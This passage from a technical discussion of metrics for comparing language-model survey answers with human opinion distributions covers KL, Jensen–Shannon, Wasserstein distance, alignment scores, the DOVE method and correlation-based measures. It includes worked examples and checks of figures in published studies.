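Human-first KL is 0.086 for the first question and 0.0008 for the second, a ratio of more than 100. Chi-square with the model's share in the denominator is 3.96 for the first and 0.0016 for the second. The ratios are smaller for Jensen–Shannon distance (0.098 and 0.017, a ratio of about 6) and Hellinger distance (0.093 and 0.014, a ratio of about 7).

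Whether the rare option should count so heavily depends on why 2% of people chose it. They may be a religious minority whose answer the model practically never produces, and total variation would barely reflect that failure. But if most of them misread the question, KL penalizes the model heavily for not reproducing noise. KL also uses the logarithm of the model's 0.01%, so that figure has to be accurate, and a few dozen sampled answers are too few to establish it.

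Nie and colleagues' results show how large the effect can be, although their models date from 2018 to 2020. The researchers collected 100 human judgments for each of 1,532 examples of a task in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for a short story's ending. ALBERT, a compact language model, was closer to the human shares than DistilBERT, a compressed one, on Jensen–Shannon distance (0.22 versus 0.31), but farther from them on KL divergence (2.96 versus 1.03).

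Nie and colleagues note that DistilBERT was highly uncertain and tended toward an even split, so it was seldom confidently wrong. ALBERT matched the majority answer on 85% of examples, compared with 61% for DistilBERT. ALBERT's high KL presumably comes from a minority of examples on which it was confident and most people disagreed with it. Giving every option an equal share scored 0.41 on KL, better than every model tested.

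Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distance, by contrast, are closely tied on any single question. In base 2, Jensen–Shannon divergence always lies between 1 and 1.44 times the squared Hellinger distance. This bound helps interpret a puzzling result in *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with Pew surveys on religion in Asia. For Gemma-3, an open-weight model from Google, switching from English to Sinhala prompts on Sri Lankan questions lowered the Jensen–Shannon score from 0.47 to 0.32, but lowered Hellinger distance only from 0.49 to 0.47.

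Shankar and colleagues suggest that local languages improve the overlap of the distributions while more fundamental shifts in probability remain. But the Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger metrics are too closely related to distinguish these two effects. The figures are compatible only if the Jensen–Shannon score is the divergence, without the square root that would make it a distance. Averaging divergences gives more weight to the questions with the largest gaps than averaging distances does, so the most likely explanation is that Sinhala prompts reduced some very large gaps while other gaps grew a little. Averaging squared Hellinger distances would have shown much the same improvement.

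### The case against cross-entropy

The most organised criticism of logarithmic scores comes from research on disagreement among annotators, who label texts to train and test language software. In the Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) shared task, teams compete to predict how annotators' labels for a text will be distributed. Earlier editions scored the predicted distributions by cross-entropy.

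The 2025 edition of LeWiDi dropped cross-entropy. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Rizzi and colleagues, who found that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan and Euclidean distance suit two-option tasks better. They also warned that the metrics they examined had limits in comparisons with more than two options. The LeWiDi organisers chose Manhattan distance for detecting irony and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and Wasserstein distance for two tasks with rating scales. The organisers concluded that the new metrics were intuitive and robust in practice, but called for more thought about how to score ordered judgments.

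Cross-entropy can score an exact prediction worse than an inaccurate one. If people split 50–50 and a model predicts exactly that, its cross-entropy is 0.69. If people split 90–10 and the model predicts 70–30, its cross-entropy is 0.44, which is a better score even though the prediction is off by 20 percentage points. Kurniawan and colleagues trace a related objection to remote sensing, where Binaghi and colleagues argued in 1999 that entropy-based measures make sense only when each item has one definite class.

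Subtracting the human entropy from the cross-entropy removes this oddity. The result is KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction on every question. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking of models that answered the same questions, because it lowers every model's score by the same amount. The oddity is therefore a serious problem for comparing scores between datasets or interpreting a single score, but not for ranking models within one dataset.

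Even after the subtraction, there is another oddity, which is that KL divergence can score equally large errors differently. If people split 90–10, predictions of 99–1 and 81–19 are both 9 points off, but their KL scores are 0.144 and 0.031. Whether that is a defect again depends on how bad it is to nearly rule out an answer that one person in ten gives.

### What proper scoring rules protect

One argument for logarithmic scores is that they are strictly proper, while Manhattan distance is not. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) gives the standard definition. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. A model scored with a strictly proper rule therefore gets its best expected score only when its distribution equals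 the true one. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) explains that accuracy is not strictly proper, because a model can change its probabilities without affecting its score as long as its top answer stays the same.

Total variation lacks this property when it scores a model against one respondent at a time. If the respondent chose option $k$, the distance is $1 - q_k$. In the running example, a model that always answers 1 has an average distance of 0.70 over all respondents, while an exact copy of the human distribution has an average of 0.765. The metric favours the model that puts all its probability on an answer at least as common as any other.

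This problem largely goes away when the reference is the shares of a whole national sample, since total variation is zero only for an exact match. It remains when the reference is only a few people. The irony dataset in LeWiDi-2025, for example, has about five annotators per text. If each of five annotators has a 30% chance of calling a text ironic, the share who do so can be 0, 20%, 40% or higher, with a median of 20%. A forecast of 20% therefore has the smallest expected Manhattan distance, slightly smaller than that of a forecast of 30%, the true probability.

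PromotionGo, a team in the competition, trained its system directly on Manhattan distance and tied for first place on this dataset. Training this way pulls forecasts toward such medians, but the published results don't show whether that affected the ranking.

Researchers who want a strictly proper rule without infinite scores can use the Brier score. It charges the sum of squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcome, where the option that occurred counts as 1 and the others as 0. Averaged over respondents, it splits in the same way as cross-entropy:

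$$\text{expected Brier score} = \Big(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\Big) + \sum_k (q_k - p_k)^2$$

The first part, called Gini impurity, depends only on people's distribution. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) describes this as a general pattern in which each strictly proper scoring rule has its own measure of uncertainty, such as Shannon entropy for the logarithmic rule and Gini impurity for the Brier score.

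The second part is the squared Euclidean distance between shares, which is at most 2. It is 0.66 for Model A and 0.04 for Model B. With five annotators and a 30% chance of "ironic", the best forecast under the Brier score is 30%, so the objections to cross-entropy don't apply to all proper scoring rules. Euclidean distance, one of the two alternatives that Rizzi and colleagues favoured, ranks predictions on a single question exactly as the Brier score does.

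The Brier score lacks the sensitivity to rare options that makes KL attractive to some researchers. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports it with Manhattan distance and cross-entropy, and Kohli reports it with KL, on the grounds that different metrics measure different things.

### The order of the options

None of these formulas uses the order of the options, so shuffling the option labels the same way in both distributions would leave every score in this section unchanged. This is appropriate for the Pew item on sex between unmarried adults, whose answers have no obvious order.

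On an ordered scale, comparing option by option ignores how far apart the options are. Suppose two models match the human distribution in the running example, except that each moves 10% of all answers off option 5. The first model moves them to option 4 and the second moves them to option 2. Because people chose options 2 and 4 equally often, both models have a total variation of 0.10 and a human-first KL of about 0.05, and they also tie on the other option-by-option metrics. But the first model has turned strong disagreement into milder disagreement, while the second has turned it into agreement. Libovický's KL scores have the same limitation because they treat the points on the World Values Survey's scales, some of which have ten points, as unordered categories.

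## Wasserstein distance and the order of the options

Wasserstein distance depends on how far answers have to move to match the human distribution, so it separates the two models that tied on every option-by-option metric. For the first model, 10% of answers have to move one step, from option 4 to option 5, which gives a distance of $0.10 \times 1 = 0.10$. For the second model, 10% have to move three steps, from option 2 to option 5, which gives a distance of $0.10 \times 3 = 0.30$.

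The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement needed to turn one answer distribution into the other, where each movement counts as the share of answers moved times the number of steps it moves. Some papers call it earth mover's distance, after the work of shovelling one heap of soil into the shape of another.

In the running example, the cheapest repair for Model A moves 28% of all answers from the midpoint to each end of the scale, two steps away, and 7% to each of options 2 and 4, one step away:

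$$2 \times (0.28 \times 2 + 0.07 \times 1) = 1.26$$

So the average answer has to move 1.26 steps.

For ordered options, there is a shortcut that avoids searching for the cheapest plan. Let $F_P(j)$ be the share of people who choose option $j$ or a lower one, and $F_Q(j)$ the same share for the model. At option 1 these shares are 0.30 for the humans and 0.02 for Model A, so 28% of the answers have to cross the boundary between options 1 and 2, whatever happens elsewhere on the scale. Adding up the crossings at all the boundaries gives the distance:

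$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} |F_P(j) - F_Q(j)|$$

| Share choosing this option or lower | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | |
| Model A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.98 | |
| Gap for A | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1.26 |
| Model B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | |
| Gap for B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Each gap is also the error in a yes/no version of the question. For example, options 1 and 2 are the two "agree" answers, so B's gap of 0.20 at option 2 means the model understates agreement by 20 percentage points. Wasserstein distance adds up these errors over every point where the scale could be split in two, whereas the binary agreement measures use only one split.

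### Why the distance is at least the gap between averages

The average answer equals $K - \sum_j F(j)$, which for the humans is $5 - 2.00 = 3.0$. The gap between two averages is therefore the sum of the same boundary gaps with their signs kept, and this can't exceed the sum of their absolute values:

$$|m - h| = \Big|\sum_j \big(F_P(j) - F_Q(j)\big)\Big| \le W(P,Q)$$

Here $m$ and $h$ are the model's and the humans' averages in scale steps. For Model A, the first two gaps are positive and the last two are negative, so they cancel in the difference between the averages but not in the Wasserstein distance. For Model B, all the mass has to move toward lower options, so the Wasserstein distance equals the difference between the averages, 0.60.

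A low Wasserstein distance guarantees that the averages are close, but a high one doesn't reveal whether the model leans to one side or has lost spread. (For bell-shaped distributions, a squared version of the distance splits exactly into these two parts.)

This bound also helps check published figures. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked three open-weight models how important God is in life, on a scale from 1 to 10. They prompted each model 100 times with each of 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States, and divided the Wasserstein distances by 9, the largest possible distance on this scale. They report that Gemma3-12B answered 7 for nearly every persona, regardless of country. Chinese respondents averaged 2.8, so a constant answer of 7 should be at least $(7 - 2.8)/9 \approx 0.47$ from their answers, but the paper gives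 0.199.

The country figures are averages over personas, not respondents, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. A model that always answered 1 would score about 0.20, so Gemma's answers for Chinese personas were probably much lower than the paper describes, unless the figure is wrong.

Czolgowski and Iyasele say the distances for China are low because 52% of respondents chose 1, and a model with concentrated answers can match such a peak more easily. That explanation works only if the model's answers are concentrated near 1.

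### When KL divergence prefers the larger error

KL divergence can rank two errors in the opposite order from Wasserstein distance. For example, two models might match the human distribution except that each moves 20% of all answers away from option 1, "agree strongly". One model moves them to option 2, milder agreement, and the other moves them to option 5, "disagree strongly".

| Metric | Moved to option 2 | Moved to option 5 |
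|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein distance (steps) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Human-first KL (nats) | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance (base 2) | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The second model's Wasserstein distance is four times the first's, but its KL divergence is slightly lower. Option 1 adds the same amount to KL for both models, $0.30 \ln 3 \approx 0.33$. The option that gained answers then reduces KL, by 0.13 for option 2 in the first model and by 0.15 for option 5 in the second. The second reduction is larger only because more people chose option 5 than option 2.

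Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA because it accounts for the order of the options. In their example, every person answers "A great deal", one model always answers "A fair amount", and another always answers "Not at all". The two models are equally wrong by KL and total variation, but on a four-point scale their Wasserstein distances from the human answers are 1 and 3.

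But researchers don't always want the extra penalty for distance. One who only needs to know how many people have strong views, in either direction, would prefer the move to option 5, because it leaves 60% of the answers at the two ends of the scale, while the move to option 2 lowers that share to 40%.

### The alignment score

To make scales of different lengths comparable, Santurkar and colleagues divided each question's distance by the length of the scale, subtracted the result from 1 and averaged over the questions:

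$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W_q}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

Here $W_q$ is the Wasserstein distance on question $q$ and $N_q$ is the number of options, excluding refusal. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical on every question. In the running example, Model A scores $1 - 1.26/4 = 0.685$ and Model B scores 0.85.

This score has become common in work on global opinion. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, applied it to 144 World Values Survey questions in 66 countries and regions. They used percentages that the models stated directly. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1's scores ranged from 0.786 for Egypt to 0.897 for the United States.

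*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) extended the score to reward models, which rate candidate replies so that a language model can be trained to produce higher-rated ones. Elle had seven reward models rate every answer option, then exponentiated the ratings and rescaled them to sum to 1. Elle also generalised the formula to accept any distance, divided by its maximum.

### Why the scores crowd toward 1

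A score near 0 is usually impossible, although the formula runs from 0 to 1. A model gets the lowest possible score on a question by putting all its answers on the end of the scale farther from the human average. If $h$ is now the human average on the 0–1 scale, that score is the smaller of $h$ and $1 - h$. It is never above 0.5, and it is 0 only if every person chose the same end of the scale.

For the divided population in the example, the lowest possible score is exactly 0.5:

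| Answers | Wasserstein distance | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all options | 0.30 | 0.925 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.850 |
| Model A | 1.26 | 0.685 |
| Always 3 | 1.50 | 0.625 |
| Always 1, or always 5 | 2.00 | 0.500 |

Equal shares contain no information about this population, but they score 0.925, higher than both models. In another example, Gemma answers 7 almost every time. Its distance of 0.293 from American personas corresponds to an alignment score of about 0.71, although 39% of American respondents answered 10.

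Subtracting from 1 also makes differences look small. DeepSeek-R1's scores for the United States and Egypt are 0.11 apart, but its distance from Egypt is about twice its distance from the United States. Liu and colleagues also tried to steer models toward Chinese opinion with a persona, five real answer distributions and a Chinese prompt. The models' average score rose 8%, from 0.812 to 0.877, while the distance fell by about a third. The distance is easier to interpret, especially when converted into steps. GPT-5's average score of 0.862 corresponds to a distance of about 1.2 steps on a ten-point scale.

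The numbers assigned to hedging options can compress the scores further. For a question with the options "Very good", "Very bad" and "Neither good nor bad", Santurkar and colleagues assign 1, 2 and 1.5. The largest possible distance is then 1, but their formula, read literally, divides by $3 - 1 = 2$, so no model could score below 0.5 on such a question. Merzlyakova and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest numbers. In their study, 84 of the 158 gender-related questions have a neutral option at 1.5.

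In Elle's study, the absolute scores depended mainly on the reward model, while the ranking of demographic groups was more stable. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.67 over all groups, but was 0.91 for income groups and only 0.05 for citizenship. Part of the difference in absolute scores may come from the scale of the ratings. If a reward model's ratings lie close together, exponentiating them gives nearly equal shares, which can score well, as the example shows.

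### Unequal steps

Like an average, a count of steps assumes equal spacing. The formula in *ChronoCulture* (2026) makes the assumption explicit by giving each option a position $a_j$ and multiplying each boundary gap by the length of the step:

$$W(P,Q) = \frac{1}{a_K - a_1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} |F_P(j) - F_Q(j)|\,(a_{j+1} - a_j)$$

With evenly spaced options, this is the earlier distance divided by the length of the scale. With the uneven spacing that reversed the ranking by average answers (0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 and 1), Model A's distance is still 0.315 and Model B's falls from 0.15 to 0.1375. B's distance is still smaller, and would be with any other spacing, because its gap is smaller than A's at every boundary. Comparing the gaps at each boundary is therefore a quick way to check whether a ranking depends on the spacing.

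The spacing between options can change how two models compare. Suppose one model moves 20% of all answers from option 1 to option 2, and another moves 20% from option 5 to option 4. With equal steps of 0.25, both have a distance of 0.05. If the step between options 1 and 2 is 0.125 and the step between options 4 and 5 is 0.375, the distances are 0.025 and 0.075.

### Questions without an order

When the options have no natural order, the numbering alone determines which errors count as large. Merzlyakova and colleagues point to a Pew question about what is better for a woman who wants to reach a top executive position. OpinionQA numbers the options 1 (having children early in her career), 2 (waiting until she is well established) and 3 (not having children at all). Replacing option 1 with option 3 therefore counts as twice as large an error as replacing it with option 2, although nothing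 in the question justifies this difference.

Many studies now choose the metric question by question. For World Values Survey questions, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) use normalised Wasserstein distance when the options are ordered and total variation when they are not. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* notes that total variation is a Wasserstein distance in which the distance between any two different options is 1.

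Others use Jensen–Shannon distance when the options have no order. Elle applied it to PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and language models, and kept Wasserstein distance for the ordered questions in OpinionQA. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) divides demographic traits the same way, using Wasserstein distance for age and income and Jensen–Shannon distance for gender and education. Levels of education usually have an order too, so deciding which traits to treat as ordered takes some judgment.

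Averaging scores from the two metrics together requires some care. The normalised Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never larger than their total variation, because no answer can move farther than the full length of the scale. For Model A, the Wasserstein distance is 0.315 and the total variation is 0.70. Errors on unordered questions, which use total variation, therefore tend to count for more in a mixed average. Reporting ordered and unordered questions separately avoids this.

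Merzlyakova and colleagues calculated the Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances for every question and added them with equal weights. When models answered in free text, the Jensen–Shannon distances were about twice as large as the Wasserstein distances, so they made up roughly two thirds of the combined score despite the equal weights.

### Refusals and "don't know"

"Refused" and "don't know" don't fall on a scale from agreement to disagreement, even when the other options do. Czolgowski and Iyasele removed both from the human data. Santurkar and colleagues compared refusals separately and found low refusal rates for the models they tested, sometimes only 1–2%.

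Merzlyakova and colleagues excluded refusals when computing Wasserstein distance but included them when computing Jensen–Shannon distance, which can make the two results very different. Suppose nobody in a survey refuses to answer, and a model refuses half the time but otherwise answers in exactly the human proportions. Its Wasserstein distance from the human answers is 0, while its Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.56.

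In their free-text condition, refusals included neutral replies and replies that matched no option. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest Jensen–Shannon distance of the three models there (0.475), but on Wasserstein distance it was practically tied with Gemma for last (0.272 and 0.271, compared with 0.249 for Mistral). The metrics' different treatment of refusals may explain part of this, although they also weigh the remaining answers differently. Reporting the refusal rate next to a Wasserstein score lets readers distinguish a model that matches people from one that matches them only when it answers.

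### DOVE and values in free text

Transport distances need only a measure of how far each category is from every other, so the categories don't have to lie on a scale. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, use this to compare essays instead of survey answers. They designed their method, DOVE, to avoid multiple-choice questions, which they argue measure a model's knowledge of values and differ too much from how people use chatbots.

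DOVE uses 15,213 human-written documents from South Korea, Japan, China and the United States, covering 824 topics, and documents that language models wrote on the same topics. A language model extracts short statements of value from each document, such as "values mutual respect". DOVE then assigns these statements to values in a codebook according to the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning).

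DOVE builds the codebook from the texts in repeated rounds. In each round, a second model tries to reconstruct documents from their codes. DOVE splits overused codes that reconstruct documents badly, and merges rarely used codes with their nearest neighbours. In Lee and colleagues' example, 1,309 initial codes shrank to 213, and near-duplicates such as "Filial Respect" and "Filial Piety" became "Filial Devotion".

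Averaging over documents gives the share of each value in the human texts, $a_g$, and in the model's texts, $a_\theta$. The cost $D_{ij}$ of moving from value $i$ to value $j$ is low when they have similar meanings or often occur together in the human documents. Leaving out a smoothing term that helps the computation, the distance is

$$\min_{\pi \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}\pi_{ij} + \gamma\,\text{KL}(\pi\mathbf{1}\,\|\,a_g) + \gamma\,\text{KL}(\pi^{T}\mathbf{1}\,\|\,a_\theta)$$

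where $\pi_{ij}$ is the share moved from $i$ to $j$. In ordinary transport, every bit of mass has to find a match. Here the two KL terms charge a penalty for mass without a match, so a value that only the model expresses need not be moved to a distant human one at great cost.

Lee and colleagues tested DOVE on twelve models by correlating its scores with how well the models detected culturally harmful content, such as hate speech. The average correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.16 for World Values Survey questions and −0.13 for GlobalOpinionQA. Replacing the transport distance with cosine similarity, a simple measure of overlap, lowered DOVE's correlation to 0.13, and removing the codebook lowered it to 0.05.

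This is modest support. A single correlation across twelve models has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and averaging over several benchmarks helps only partly because the twelve models are always the same. A model might also be good at detecting hate speech without expressing a culture's values in its own essays. Another test measured whether scores are more strongly correlated between similar cultures than between dissimilar ones. DOVE's result was close to zero (0.009) and slightly below that of the World Values Survey questions (0.010). The comparison without transport used only cosine similarity, so total variation or Jensen–Shannon distance on the same codes might have done as well.

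Lee and colleagues also say that DOVE captures differences between subgroups within a culture, but it does so only in part because $a_g$ and $a_\theta$ are averages over documents. Suppose half the writers in a country stress family duty and the other half stress personal freedom. A model that gives both values equal weight in every essay would have the same average shares as these writers. The costs reflect which values occur together in human documents, but the formula doesn't use the model's own combinations of values.

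## Metrics based on correlation

Researchers use correlation for two unrelated purposes. Some correlate the model's average answers with the human averages across questions, to see whether both are high on the same questions. Others correlate the answers to different questions across respondents, to see whether opinions that go together in people also go together in the model's output. A model can score perfectly on either measure and very badly on the other, so saying that a model "correlates with human answers" means little without specifying whether the correlation is across questions or across respondents.

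### Correlating averages across questions

Let $m_q$ and $h_q$ again be the model's and the humans' average answers to question $q$ on the 0–1 scale, and let $\bar m$ and $\bar h$ be the means of these averages over all questions. Pearson's correlation between the two sets of averages is

$$r = \frac{\sum_q (m_q - \bar m)(h_q - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_q (m_q - \bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_q (h_q - \bar h)^2}}$$

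It equals 1 whenever the points $(h_q, m_q)$ lie on a rising straight line, whatever the height and slope of the line. Suppose the human averages on four questions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Adding 0.2 to each of them leaves $r$ at 1, and so does halving each one's deviation from their overall mean of 0.45:

| Model's averages | Pearson's $r$ | MSD | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 (exact copy) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
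| 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 (0.2 added) | 1 | 0.040 | 0.62 |
| 0.325, 0.425, 0.475, 0.575 (deviations halved) | 1 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| 0.525, 0.625, 0.675, 0.775 (both changes) | 1 | 0.048 | 0.40 |

The last column is the concordance coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989 for checking whether two sets of measurements agree. It keeps the covariance between the two sets, $s_{mh}$, but changes what the covariance is divided by:

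$$\rho_c = \frac{2s_{mh}}{s_m^2 + s_h^2 + (\bar m - \bar h)^2} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSD}}{s_m^2 + s_h^2 + (\bar m - \bar h)^2}$$

Here $s_m^2$ and $s_h^2$ are the variances of the model's and people's averages across questions. The denominator in the second form is the MSD we would expect if we assigned the model's averages to the questions at random, so concordance measures how much better the real assignment is than a random one. It reaches 1 only when the model's average matches people's on every question.

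Another weakness of both $r$ and concordance is that they depend on the direction in which researchers code each question. For example, if people average 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 on four questions and a model averages 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, both metrics are 0. If researchers reverse the coding of the second and fourth questions, so that 1 means disagreement instead of agreement, the human averages become 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the model's become 0.7, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, and both metrics rise to 0.96. The MSD is 0.005 under either coding, because no answer has changed.

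Reversing some questions spread the averages over more of the scale, and $r$ depends on the size of the model's errors relative to that spread. Leaving questions on their original scales has a similar effect. A model that always picks the midpoint averages 2.5 on four-point questions and 5.5 on ten-point questions, and human averages will mostly be higher on the ten-point questions too.

### What a correlation of 0.77 leaves open

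*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) shows how much a high correlation between averages can hide. Its main dataset, the Megastudy, covers 18 studies in which a language model predicted each participant's answers from a persona built from that person's earlier survey records. Across 133 questions, GPT-4.1's average predictions correlated with the average human answers at 0.774.

The predictions varied much less than people's answers. On the median question, the standard deviation of the predictions was 0.63 times that of the answers, so their variance was about 40% as large. The ratio of standard deviations was 0.58 and 0.49 in two other datasets, and 0.99 in a fourth, where GPT-3 had predicted answers to four questions from a 2016 election survey.

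To test whether the predictions distinguished between people, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's human average from both the predictions and the answers, then correlated the remainders across all pairs of person and question. The squared correlation was 4.44% for GPT-4.1 in the Megastudy and between 1.83% and 10.77% in the other datasets. Like any correlation, it ignores the size of the predicted deviations. When the researchers reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, the figure fell to at most 0.036%, so the small link to individuals was real. A correlation of averages would not detect the swap, because exchanging predictions between people who answered the same question doesn't change the average prediction.

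A much simpler predictor scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1, with 76.91 against 75.80. It predicted that each person would give the average answer of the other participants. A score of 100 means that every prediction is exact.

People's answers are partly noise, which no model can predict. In one of the datasets, Twin-2K-500, the same people answered the same questions twice, and 61.2% of the variance around the question averages was stable between the two occasions. The language model explained 5.28% of the variance, or about 9% of the stable part. A conventional regression on the same records explained 15.35%. This comparison favors the regression, which was trained on other participants' answers to the questions it was predicting, but it shows that the records held more information than the language model used.

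The same study also has a case where correlation and distance lead to different conclusions. In Twin-2K-500, training GPT-4.1-mini further on human answers lowered its correlation with the human averages from 0.70 to 0.29, but the average absolute gap hardly changed, from 11.5 to 11.8 points out of 100. In the Megastudy, further training lowered the correlation from 0.77 to 0.59 and more than doubled the gap, from 8.6 to 20.3 points. A researcher who reported only correlations would think performance had deteriorated more in Twin-2K-500.

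### Correlating answers across respondents

The other use of correlation concerns the joint distribution. Return to the two yes/no questions about religion in society and mothers of young children, with half the respondents saying yes to each. Suppose the correlation between the two answers is 0.3 among people and 0.8 across a model's runs. The four combinations then have these shares:

| | Yes to both | Yes, no | No, yes | No to both |
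|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (correlation 0.3) | 32.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Model (correlation 0.8) | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |

Mean squared difference, KL divergence, total variation and Wasserstein distance are all 0 on both questions, because the people and the model's runs both split 50–50 on each one. But 35% of the people answer yes to one question and no to the other, compared with only 10% of the model's runs.

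The self-correlation distance, which Libovický introduced, is built to detect this. For every pair of questions $i$ and $j$, the researcher computes the Pearson correlation across human respondents, $R^H_{ij}$, and the same correlation across model runs, $R^M_{ij}$. The distance is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two matrices, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries:

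$$d_{\text{corr}} = \lVert R^M - R^H \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(R^M_{ij} - R^H_{ij}\right)^2}$$

In the example, the diagonal entries are 1 in both matrices and cancel. The other two entries each differ by 0.5, so the distance is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25} \approx 0.71$.

If a researcher reverses the coding of a question for both people and the model, the question's correlations change sign in both matrices, and the distance between the matrices stays the same. This is an advantage over correlating averages.

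The metric requires runs that contain answers to every question, and those answers must vary between runs. If a model gives the same answer to a question in every run, that question's correlations are undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Greedy decoding causes this on all questions. Sampled answers can also cause it when variance collapse is severe, and the researcher then has to drop the question or set its correlations to zero, which treats it as unrelated to every other question. Nearly constant answers are also a problem because the correlation can depend on a single run. If a model deviates from its usual answer once in 100 runs on each of two questions, the correlation between them is 1 when both deviations fall in the same run and −0.01 when they don't.

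Correlations also don't depend on averages or spread. A model could match the human correlation matrix exactly even if it chose the midpoint of every scale 80% of the time, so the self-correlation distance is only useful alongside a metric that compares answers to individual questions.

### A puzzle in the published norms

A correlation matrix for 143 questions has 143 ones on its diagonal, so its Frobenius norm is at least $\sqrt{143} \approx 12$. Libovický reports a norm of 1.66 for the American answers and norms between 1.06 and 1.55 for the other five countries. The paper describes no scaling that would explain values below 12.

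The calculation must also divide by something, because leaving out the diagonal can't by itself bring the norm down to 1.66. Even if the 2,596 Americans had answered every question independently, chance alone would produce correlations with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{2596} \approx 0.02$, and the norm of the $143 \times 142 = 20{,}306$ off-diagonal entries would be about 2.8. The divisor can't be 143, because no norm could then exceed 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{143}$, with the diagonal left out, implies a typical correlation of about 0.14 between two questions in the American data, which is believable for a broad survey of values.

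The scale matters because it determines what a model with independent answers would score, and without that baseline a distance such as 1.3 is impossible to judge. Independence makes all correlations off the diagonal zero. What remains of the difference is the human matrix itself, so the distance equals the human norm, 1.66 for the United States. (If the reported norms include the diagonal after division by $\sqrt{143}$, the figure is $\sqrt{1.66^2 - 1} \approx 1.32$. Both figures assume a great many runs, since noise from a small number would push them up.)

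Pairs of countries are 0.64 to 0.95 apart. The English-language models with sampled answers are 1.17 to 2.13 from the United States, so some of them are farther from Americans than a model whose answers are uncorrelated with each other. The paper interprets the large distances as a sign of overly rigid answers. This is convincing for models with norms far above the human one, but a large distance alone could equally come from answers that are barely correlated.

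The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The distance between two matrices can't be smaller than the difference between their norms. Mistral, prompted in Czech to reason before answering, has a norm of 3.32, and Iran has a norm of 1.06. The distance between them should therefore be at least 2.26, but the reported distance is 2.09. Perhaps the comparison with Iran covers fewer questions than Mistral's norm does. In any case, the baseline of 1.66 is approximate, and it is safer to compute one with the same code that produces the scores. Shuffling the model's answers to each question separately across runs provides such a baseline, because it removes the correlations and leaves every answer distribution unchanged.

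### Strength and pattern

The self-correlation distance can give the same score to a model that exaggerates the relationship between two questions and a model that misses it. For example, if the human correlation is 0.3, models with correlations of 0.6 and 0 are equally far from it.

Another way to compare the matrices is to list the correlations above the diagonal of each and compute Pearson's $r$ between the two lists. This pattern score measures whether the correlations rise and fall across the same pairs of questions, regardless of their overall strength. Suppose three pairs of questions have human correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a model's correlations are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The pattern score is a perfect 1, but the self-correlation distance is 0.73, worse than the 0.53 for independent answers. The two scores are useful together because each can reveal differences that the other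 misses.

Psychologists have often studied correlations between values by mapping them. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones such as stimulation and self-direction side by side and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity on opposite sides. Multidimensional scaling turns a correlation matrix into a similar map by placing strongly correlated values close together. Misplaced values are easy to spot on a map, but two dimensions can't show every correlation accurately, and rescaling two maps to the same size hides differences in the strength of their correlations.

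### Psychometric audits

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used the pattern score in a wider audit of 37 language models. For the human data, 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their performance and engagement at work and about organisational change. Each model received profiles of 100 of these employees, with eleven fields such as age, education and position, and answered all 68 questions as each person would.

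The audit combines five comparisons into one score between 0 and 1: answer distributions, the correlation pattern, the reliability of one scale, an indirect effect of attitudes on performance, and differences between demographic groups. The best language model scored 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89 against all 263.

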